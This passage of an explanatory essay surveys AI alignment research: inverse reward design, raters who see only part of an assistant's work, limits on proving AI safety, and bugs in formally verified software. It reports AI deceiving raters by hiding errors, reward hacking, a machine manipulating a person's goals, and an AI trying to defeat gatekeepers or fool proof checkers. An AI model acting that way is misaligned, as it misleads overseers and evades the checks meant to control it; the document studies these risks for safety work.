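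All these people were simulated because researchers would need to know a real person's true reward function to check a machine's inference about it. They could infer that function only from what the person does or says, which would mean making the same assumptions they want to test.

### A written goal as evidence

Designers often give a machine a reward function directly, and may misstate it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Their machine assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the conditions the designer had in mind:

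P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(V/β)

Here V measures how well the resulting behaviour would achieve the true goal in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, and her reward function includes no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally will drive through lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that there was no lava in the tests. The reward function would have worked equally well there whether or not Alice minded lava, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

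This only leaves the robot uncertain. Suppose its prior gives a 2% chance that lava would destroy it, at a loss of 100, and the route through the lava saves time worth 4. The expected loss is 2, less than the 4 it would gain, so a robot that maximised expected utility would still drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to choose the route whose worst plausible reward is highest. Under that rule, the robot goes round the lava.

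In simulated grids, the literal robot drove through the lava and the cautious one avoided it. The cautious robot avoided the lava even when it had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings that looked unlike anything in training. Another test targeted reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors that had always agreed in training now disagreed about some squares. The literal robot went to those squares because the sensor in its reward function rated them highly, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

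The method could help the traveller's car. If its designers tested it only on journeys to work, where a delay does little harm, their instruction to minimise average driving time would be weak evidence of what the traveller wants on a trip to the airport. But the car would need information about how the designers tested it, and the method assumes that their instruction produced good driving in those tests. If the car drove rudely on the way to work and nobody noticed, it would infer that the designers approved of rude driving. A machine that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid safe things, such as a new bridge, along with dangers such as lava.

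### Raters who see only part of the result

The people who rate a language model's work often can't see everything the model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what a model learns from such ratings. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages.

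Suppose, using invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and skipping the package is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −8 because it takes longer to find. The normal installation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, and the installation that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

When the package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, an empty log seems worth −2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so training favours it over leaving errors visible, which is worth 2.5. Training would favour leaving errors visible only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

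Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, it will learn to produce long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this fault overjustification, and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step. Suppose raters see only part of what happens, the trained policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the highest ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must then have at least one of the two faults, assuming that each situation always looks the same to the rater.

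Both faults can occur even when raters are careful. In the example, the rater reasons sensibly from the log. The error is in the training method, which uses the rater's judgement of the log as if it were a judgement of the installation.

One remedy is to model what the rater believed. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the ratings can't be used to work out how much people value each case, and a machine might infer that people like having errors hidden. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings do contain enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal. That is a better guarantee than Skalse and Abate found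 for discounting, but someone still has to find out what raters believe.

The effect also appears outside toy examples. Lang and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when raters had limited time or saw only part of the result. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. Rater error is only one possible cause of such behaviour, in the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra as in other models, because a model can also learn to deceive from automatic scores that reward finished tasks. Replacing raters with automatic scoring therefore shifts the mistake from the raters to the designer who writes the scoring rule.

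### Whether there is anything stable to learn

This section has assumed so far that people have a utility function, which their mistakes obscure. Some critics deny that they have one. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A machine could hold them to their earlier choice, if it treats impatience as an error, or hand over the $100, if it treats impatience as a preference. Asking them doesn't always settle which is right. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

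*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues against any fixed mathematical target for human values. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, no single utility function can represent them, because a utility function ranks every outcome on one scale. For example, a platform that moderates posts has to weigh free expression against users' safety, and on Berlin's view there is no correct weighting.

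One reply, proposed by Benavoli and colleagues, is to learn several utility functions for each person and accept that some options are incomparable. Spizzirri answers that this only postpones the problem, because the platform must eventually remove the post or leave it up, and so must weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask someone. That is true, but a human moderator faces the same choice. The objection is strong against a machine that is supposed to find the right answer. It is much weaker against one that rules out the clearly worse options and leaves the rest to people, though this approach requires asking many questions.

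Spizzirri also argues that a capable machine changes the meaning of the values it has learned. Its designers might teach an assistant to get users' consent before doing anything important. If users later come to trust it like a friend, they may agree to things they would once have refused, and the original idea of consent doesn't cover that case. Spizzirri thinks the danger comes from no longer revising a specification. Russell likewise rejects aligning a system once and leaving it to run. An assistance-game machine keeps revising its estimate of what people want, but its model of how behaviour reflects preferences is also a specification, and it usually stays fixed.

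A machine might gain by changing what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen by accident. Suppose a woman's present goal would bring a reward of 50. By manipulating her, the machine could give her a new, easily satisfied goal that would bring 200, while her present goal would still bring 49.5. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being the one that counts, manipulation is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 49.5, or about 51, which is more than the 50 it would get without manipulating her. Designers could forbid this by saying that only her present goal counts, but the machine would then also ignore changes she made for good reasons.

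### Whose preferences

Even perfect knowledge of each person's choices wouldn't show how to combine their preferences. Suppose two passengers disagree about a car window. Ann's utility is 1 with it open and 0 with it closed, and Ben's is 0 with it open and 2 with it closed. Their total utility is higher with the window closed. But multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 3 changes none of her choices, and it makes the total higher with the window open. The decision therefore depends on the scale of each person's utilities, which their choices don't reveal. A wrong β, which was harmless before, now matters too, because it would inflate one passenger's utilities relative to the other's.

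The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each member meet the usual consistency conditions and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A designer could put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. This treats people alike in one sense, but it counts one person's mild dislike of draughts as much as another person's illness that draughts make worse.

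Voting avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it can fail to produce a ranking. If one passenger ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These difficulties are much older than AI, and legislatures and courts work despite them. But they mean that "beneficial" has no agreed definition for a machine that serves many people, so a proof of benefit has to start from someone's choice of how to weigh those people's preferences.

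### Errors that learning keeps

A machine can learn what people want despite their random mistakes, because these cancel out over many observations. It can also correct for a lasting bias if its designers have described the bias, or if it has seen the same person work on tasks with known goals. These tasks tend to be simple, such as copying a blueprint in Minecraft. Nobody has shown that people err in the same way when they choose a career or vote on a power station.

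If the machine's model of a person leaves out a bias, the machine will mistake the effects of that bias for preferences. It will infer that the late traveller doesn't care about catching flights, and that a rater misled by a clean log likes clean logs. Mistaken beliefs have the same effect. If the farmer approves a fertiliser without knowing that it will poison the well, a machine that assumes the farmer knew will conclude that clean water matters little to them. It will then be less likely to warn the farmer about the water next time, even though they need the warning.

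## Can safety be proved by computation at all?

Some researchers argue that even if designers had a perfect statement of what people want, they couldn't prove that a capable machine would act on it. An opinion article in Scientific American calls alignment "a fool's errand", and several recent papers present proofs that guaranteeing it is impossible. Most of these proofs build on two old theorems about questions that no computer program can answer.

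### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from ten until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem, which came up in Nayebi's proof about corrigibility, is to write a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will finish.

Turing's proof that no checker can tell whether any given program will finish or run forever begins by assuming that one exists. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the answer is "finishes", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that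 predicts whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up their own book and does the opposite will always prove the catalogue wrong.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended the halting argument to harm, much as Nayebi later did for disobedience. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates it with a safe that must stay shut. A program runs another program, A, in isolation and opens the safe if A finishes. The first program is therefore harmful exactly when A halts, so anyone who could recognise every harmful program could also solve the halting problem.

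Watching a program run doesn't prove that it is safe. Another of Pérez-Acle's programs checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

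In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever output the DNA sequence of a pathogen. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that concerns only how it is written.

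### Choosing one program instead of judging them all

These theorems are about procedures that must give the right answer for *every* program. Someone who wants a safe machine doesn't need such a procedure, because they can choose a program that comes with a proof of safety and reject any that doesn't. The steering rule for the car in the roadworks had a one-line proof, which is still valid despite Turing's theorem. The builder would also reject the program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts, because nobody can supply a valid proof that it is safe.

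Melo and colleagues turn this reply into a design principle. They would start with a few components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve that property. This gives infinitely many acceptable systems, even though nobody can sort all possible systems into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

They also want every system to be certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could then run it on every possible input and check each output. But even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a separate program, the judge, that examines each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system then releases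 only outputs the judge accepts, whatever the network has learned.

A language model takes a fixed time to produce one word, but an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is done may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems safer, since the penalty only stops an agent that actually maximises that utility.

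A machine can do harm and then halt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned. They also assume that someone has already written a judge that correctly recognises acceptable outputs. If people have misstated what they want, the judge will apply the wrong standard.

### What a strict gatekeeper has to turn away

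Pérez-Acle calculates what this approach gives up. An AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which has one set of rules for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict needs a "receipt", which is evidence a machine can check in finite time.

Any violation of the rule "never open the safe" can be proved by giving the number of steps after which the program opens the safe. But no set of proof rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The rule "every customer eventually gets an answer" is even harder to check. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer today doesn't guarantee an answer for the next, so no set of proof rules can identify without error all the programs that keep the rule, or all those that break it. This matters for provable benefit because a machine can avoid harm by doing nothing,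 but it has to act to benefit anyone.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to find a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for a receipt certifying that it is safe, and opens the safe only if it finds one. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. In four tests, such a program was only about 940 characters longer than the certifier that failed to approve it.

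None of this rules out choosing a program that comes with a proof. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The list can leave out any number of other safe programs. Linux already works this way with eBPF programs, which are small programs that users want to add to the core of the operating system. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

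To see how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for only 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Ordinary programs therefore rarely cause the problem, while programs written to defeat the gatekeeper always do. Random programs are a poor guide to what an AI would submit, though, and an AI with the wrong objective might have a reason to try to defeat the gatekeeper.

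### Machines that rewrite themselves

A program that has been proved safe may later change itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system, but applies Rice's theorem to the property of *staying* safe and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only an AI that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

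The proof assumes that the rewriting rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Designers can choose a rule that never does this, such as adopting a new version only if it comes with a checked proof of safety and otherwise keeping the old one. Suppose the car in the roadworks can adjust its steering after every step. Instead of always removing a fifth of its offset x, it removes a fraction k of its own choosing, so its next offset is

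x′ = (1 − k)x + w, where −1 ≤ w ≤ 1

If k is between 0.1 and 1.9 and x is between −10 and 10, then (1 − k)x is between −9 and 9, so the car stays within its limit. This guarantee holds no matter how many times the car changes k within that range.

The car is a very narrow machine, while Gumbau Mezquita's claim is about general ones. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting how a system rewrites itself avoids the theorem but also limits its self-improvement. A system that needs a proof for every change must wait while the proof is checked, and it can't make safe changes whose proofs are too complex. A company racing less careful rivals may not accept those delays. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that lasting certificates are impossible.

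Gumbau Mezquita also disagrees with Melo and colleagues, arguing that a guarantee must hold on every possible finite computer and that, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can establish this in general. The earlier reply applies here too. A builder needs a proof only for the machine they are building, or for a family of machines chosen because one proof covers them all.

The paper also criticizes the plan to have one AI supervise another. A supervisor that fully understood a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with identifying this "verifier regress" in 2017. The argument applies to AI systems that monitor each other's behaviour, but much less to proof checkers, which can be as simple as the 300-line program that Tegmark and Omohundro describe.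 The regress then ends at a program short enough for people to inspect, although they still have to trust their inspection and the hardware that runs the program.

### How long checking can take

Real computers have limited memory and people don't run programs forever, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. But checking can take so long that this hardly matters. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, a checker can run it for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. With no time limit, a program with m bits of memory can pass through 2ᵐ different states before it has to repeat one, and for some programs a checker that is always right needs roughly that many steps.

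Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks, such as the tiny one that steered the car, is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input makes the network fail by running the network on it. But every known method of finding such an input, or showing that none exists, takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most experts believe that no fast method exists.

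Transformers, the networks behind most language models, may be even harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each position in a text draws on just one other position at a time. It proves that deciding whether such a network accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the network. This is a basic safety question if "accepts" means "responds to with something forbidden".

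A small transformer can count to numbers of the order of 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so the shortest text it accepts can be about that long. When N is 9, this is about 10¹⁵⁴ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever send such a text. Deployed models accept texts only up to a fixed length, which removes the most extreme difficulty, but there are still far too many texts to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 words.

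These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network, but particular networks may be easy to verify. A similar problem in logic is deciding whether a formula is true for every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. No known method is fast for every formula. But we can see that "(a or not a) and (b or not b)", continued for 1,000 variables, is always true without trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Developers can likewise build a network so that it is easy to verify, and practical verifiers already exploit such structure. For a large model built without verification in mind, we can't tell from the theorems whether checking would take a minute or longer than the age of the universe.

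*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a trilemma in which a verifier can't be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast all at once, though it can have any two of these properties. A verifier that approves everything is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also passes every misaligned system. Builders who accept only programs with proofs give up completeness, which matters much less than losing soundness or speed if they can find a useful program that passes.

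Agarwal also argues that a limited number of observations can't certify behaviour on unlimited inputs. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 for any number above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs for 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so tests on those numbers can't distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the code will see the threshold. The example is a good argument against relying on tests, and it makes proof look better by comparison.

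### The five pillars of *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claims, with five "pillars of impossibility". It begins with the paradox that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well, but could make it safe only with examples that cover all those rules. This is a fair objection to a complete specification of human values, but it has less force against a limited one, such as a list of pathogens whose DNA a laboratory machine must not make.

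One argument against proving safety by computation is that verification is intractable even if people tolerate a small rate of failure. Yao proves this for systems with m-bit inputs and tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, and argues that the tolerance society will demand, about one failure in a billion, is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem stops applying to that tolerance as inputs get longer, because 2⁻ᵐ is less than one in a billion once m reaches 30. At m = 29 the theorem does apply, but a computer that tried a million inputs per second could test all of the roughly 537 million in about nine minutes.

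Yao also claims that safe networks have "measure zero" among all possible networks, as a line does in a plane, so training will practically never find one. The proof relies on a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's weights, but Yao then asserts that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. These two statements conflict. If the margin is 5 and the requirement is 3, continuity means that all sufficiently small changes to the weights leave the margin above 3. The steering fraction k is a simple example, since every value from 0.1 to 1.9 is safe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) kept the probability of a hazard below 1%. That share is small but not zero, and training doesn't choose policies at random as the experiment did.

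In a related calculation, only one in 65,536 of the possible functions of four yes-or-no inputs is safe, but this assumes that exactly one function is safe. Four such inputs have 16 combinations, and if safety dictated the answer for only one of them, half of all the functions would be safe.

Yao's argument also rests on the claim that a machine can't learn to prevent a one-in-a-million disaster without more than a million observations. This is roughly right for a machine that learns only from experience, but designers can also write a rule or prove a limit. Yao only sketches proofs of the remaining claims, that safety rules contain too much information for a network to store and that training for ability works against safety.

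The paper's best argument is its defence of worst-case analysis. Programmers often use methods that are slow in the worst case because such cases seldom occur in practice. But a capable AI with the wrong objective would search for the rare inputs on which a safeguard fails, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers little protection. This is a reason to seek proofs that cover every input. Yao leaves that possibility open, listing systems that are "safe by construction" among the ways forward.

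### Safety without a final proof

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws a more practical conclusion from the same theorems. Großmann acknowledges that the theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers general guarantees for open-ended use unachievable. The paper criticises MIRI's demand that AI development stop until alignment is solved, because this treats safety as a problem that can be solved once and for all. Großmann would rather have developers and institutions continually monitor AI's effects on society, hold people accountable for the systems they deploy, and become better at recovering from harm.

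This advice doesn't depend on proof being impossible. Even a very low failure rate produces many failures at a large scale. If an AI system fails once in a million tasks and people give it a billion tasks a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Harm can also arise when every program meets its specification. Großmann describes a policing system that sends more officers to areas with more recorded crime. The officers record more crime there, so the system sends still more of them. A proof that the system always follows the recorded figures wouldn't stop this.

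But monitoring faces the same mathematical limits. Großmann writes that Alfonseca and colleagues' result also applies to judging an AI's actions while it runs, and Ball and colleagues (2026) have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorems are therefore no reason to prefer monitoring to proof. A better reason to monitor is that people may notice harms that nobody thought to put in a specification.

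Yampolskiy's regress also matters in practice, because every proof depends on something people trust but haven't proved. For example, Großmann objects that guaranteed safe AI relies on its world model being accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an environment that keeps changing, particularly when the AI itself causes some of the changes.

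## Does a proof about a model hold in the world?

The certificate for the car in the roadworks holds only if the error in its model is small. The steering reduces an offset of 10 centimetres to 8, so the car would stay within its limit even if wind and bumps pushed it by 2 centimetres, twice what the engineers assumed. If lorries can push it by 3, the certificate no longer guarantees that the car will stay within its limit.

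The car may still be fine. In ordinary driving, with pushes of at most 1, a car that starts near the middle never gets more than 5 centimetres away from it. One push of 3 from a passing lorry would take it from 5 centimetres to 7. Three more in a row would take it to 8.6, 9.88 and then 10.9, which is over the limit. The danger depends on how often lorries pass in long lines, and the engineers' model doesn't include lorries.

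Their figure for the wind is an error in the world model, but people can also make mistakes in two other places. One is the safety specification, which limits only the car's distance from the middle of the lane. A car could meet it and still run over a worker standing in the lane. The other is the link between the car in the proof and the car on the road. If a mechanic mounts the camera 3 centimetres off centre, the steering removes a fifth of a mismeasured offset, and a car 10 centimetres from the middle can move to 8 + 0.6 + 1 = 9.6 centimetres. That is still within the limit, but if the camera is 6 centimetres off, the car can reach 10.2 centimetres, which is outside it.

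Engineers can include some of their doubt about the model in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a tenth of a second, this lower bound is about 96% for an hour (36,000 steps) but only 42% for a day. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't always cause an accident. But someone has to estimate ε, and engineers who have overlooked a hazard, such as lorries, will underestimate it.

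### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson thinks these gaps rule out strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most, at least in the near term. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

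Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, has answered Dickson and other critics, including Hatfield-Dodds (2024). In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification but objects that many papers overstate what it can do.

Dickson's main objection is that the physical world is too complex to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating a virus in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

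Ammann replies that a guarantee needs bounds, not exact predictions. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that a full defence built on this idea is beyond present abilities. It would also cover only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass. A simpler option is a synthesiser that makes only sequences a biosafety board has approved. The proof then doesn't require modelling any biology, but it offers no protection if the board approves the wrong sequence.

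Even a perfect model needs data about starting conditions. Dickson points out that Google's scan of one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model can allow for every starting point within a range. The car's certificate, for example, holds for any position between −10 and 10 at which the car enters the roadworks. This works when the range is narrow enough to be useful. If a model has to allow for everything a person might believe or do after reading a message, hardly any message will pass verification.

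Surroundings also change, and Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at most. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if the system has a monitor and a backup controller, as a gatekeeper would. Suppose the car's monitor detects the first push of 3, which has taken the car to 7, and switches to harsher steering that removes half the offset at each step. The next offset is at most 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, and the car stays within the limit however many lorries follow. This steering would be uncomfortable for passengers on a normal drive, but it is only needed until the lorries have gone.

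The backup also has limits, and a long series of pushes of 6 would defeat it. Monitoring requires understanding a change as well as noticing it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a car in worsening visibility must work out what the change means for its safety. A backup also can't help with an action like releasing a virus, which can't be corrected a moment later the way steering can.

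Dickson and Ammann largely agree about broad harms. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will never spread misinformation, when a user might post it online or put it in a political speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but would use it for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software. Ammann argues that securing these would make it harder for a dangerous AI, or a person using one, to cause a disaster.

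Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A user can't inspect a chatbot on a distant server at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs, but doubts that it will transform modelling before superintelligence arrives, by which time it would be too late. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science. Ammann expects AI to help people write models much as it already helps them write code. AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs.

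Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex. They argue that every plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least lets people see what those beliefs are. This is an advantage over testing. They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try.

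### Bugs in verified systems

Software gives the best evidence of what goes wrong after a successful proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16.

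| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One check could never fail |
| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

The protocols are the rules that keep the copies consistent, and they are notoriously hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so finding none in the verified ones is strong evidence that the proofs worked. But nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. One occurred because Verdi's programmers had assumed that a request from the network would always arrive in one piece. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code. All three systems were research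 prototypes, so the numbers may not be typical of commercial software.

One easily missed specification error involved duplicate requests. Computers resend a request if they get no reply, so a server has to recognise duplicates, or a repeated "add 1" will count twice. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and added a comment to the code explaining it.

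A test in April 2026 found the same pattern in software that AI had written. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another AI agent's attack on the AI-written version of zlib, whose main theorem covers all data smaller than a gigabyte. The agent had not been told that the code was verified. The blog post reports that more than 105 million runs on deliberately malformed inputs revealed no memory fault in the verified code.

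The agent found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the program that opens archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could crash it by listing an enormous size for its contents. The other was in the software that runs every Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. The largest number it could handle was 2⁶⁴ − 1, after which it started again from 0, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved, which is the kind of fault that hackers exploit.

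In July 2026, the proof checker Lean accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which was then open, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was written with help from AI. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The developers released a fix an hour after they received the bug report.

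A checker that accepts one false statement can be made to accept any other, including the statement that a dangerous program is safe. A second checker helps, and Lean's release notes describe other kernel bugs that an outside checker would have caught. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. A bug this obscure is a small worry for ordinary mathematics, but it matters more when the proofs come from an AI that would gain by fooling the checker.

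### Proofs of almost nothing

When AI writes the specification as well as the program, a successful proof may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, following a method another team published in 2025. The model made ten attempts at each of 164 simple programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when a program finishes. For these, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would stop. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.

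These figures reflect the method more than the model's ability, because the example the method gives the model has no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate specification. Their own system requires that reference, yet 11% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 15% on another failed tests that the system hadn't been given. They illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass verification.

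AI can also copy a program's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 programs people wrote for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave language models each program and the contest's task description, and asked for a formal specification of what the program should do. A wrong program should fail verification against a good specification.

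Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the error or because the model had described what the program did instead of what the task required. Suppose a railway charges half fare for children under 12, but its program applies the discount only to those under 10. A model that reads the program may write "under 10" in the specification, and the program will pass the proof despite the mistake. Wang and colleagues tried having the model work out the requirements before it saw the program, but this and other refinements did not fully solve the problem. A rival method that used reasoning in ordinary language instead of proof was better at telling whether a program did what the task required.

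### How people could audit a specification

If trust comes to depend mainly on specifications, as Ammann expects, people will need good ways to audit them. Often people just read the specifications, and it is easy to miss problems that way. Fonseca and colleagues say that even they did not notice IronFleet's omission at first.

A better method is to break the program on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and reruns the verification. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't cover what the disabled part did. Auditors can also test a specification directly with right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, it should accept 7 and reject 0.

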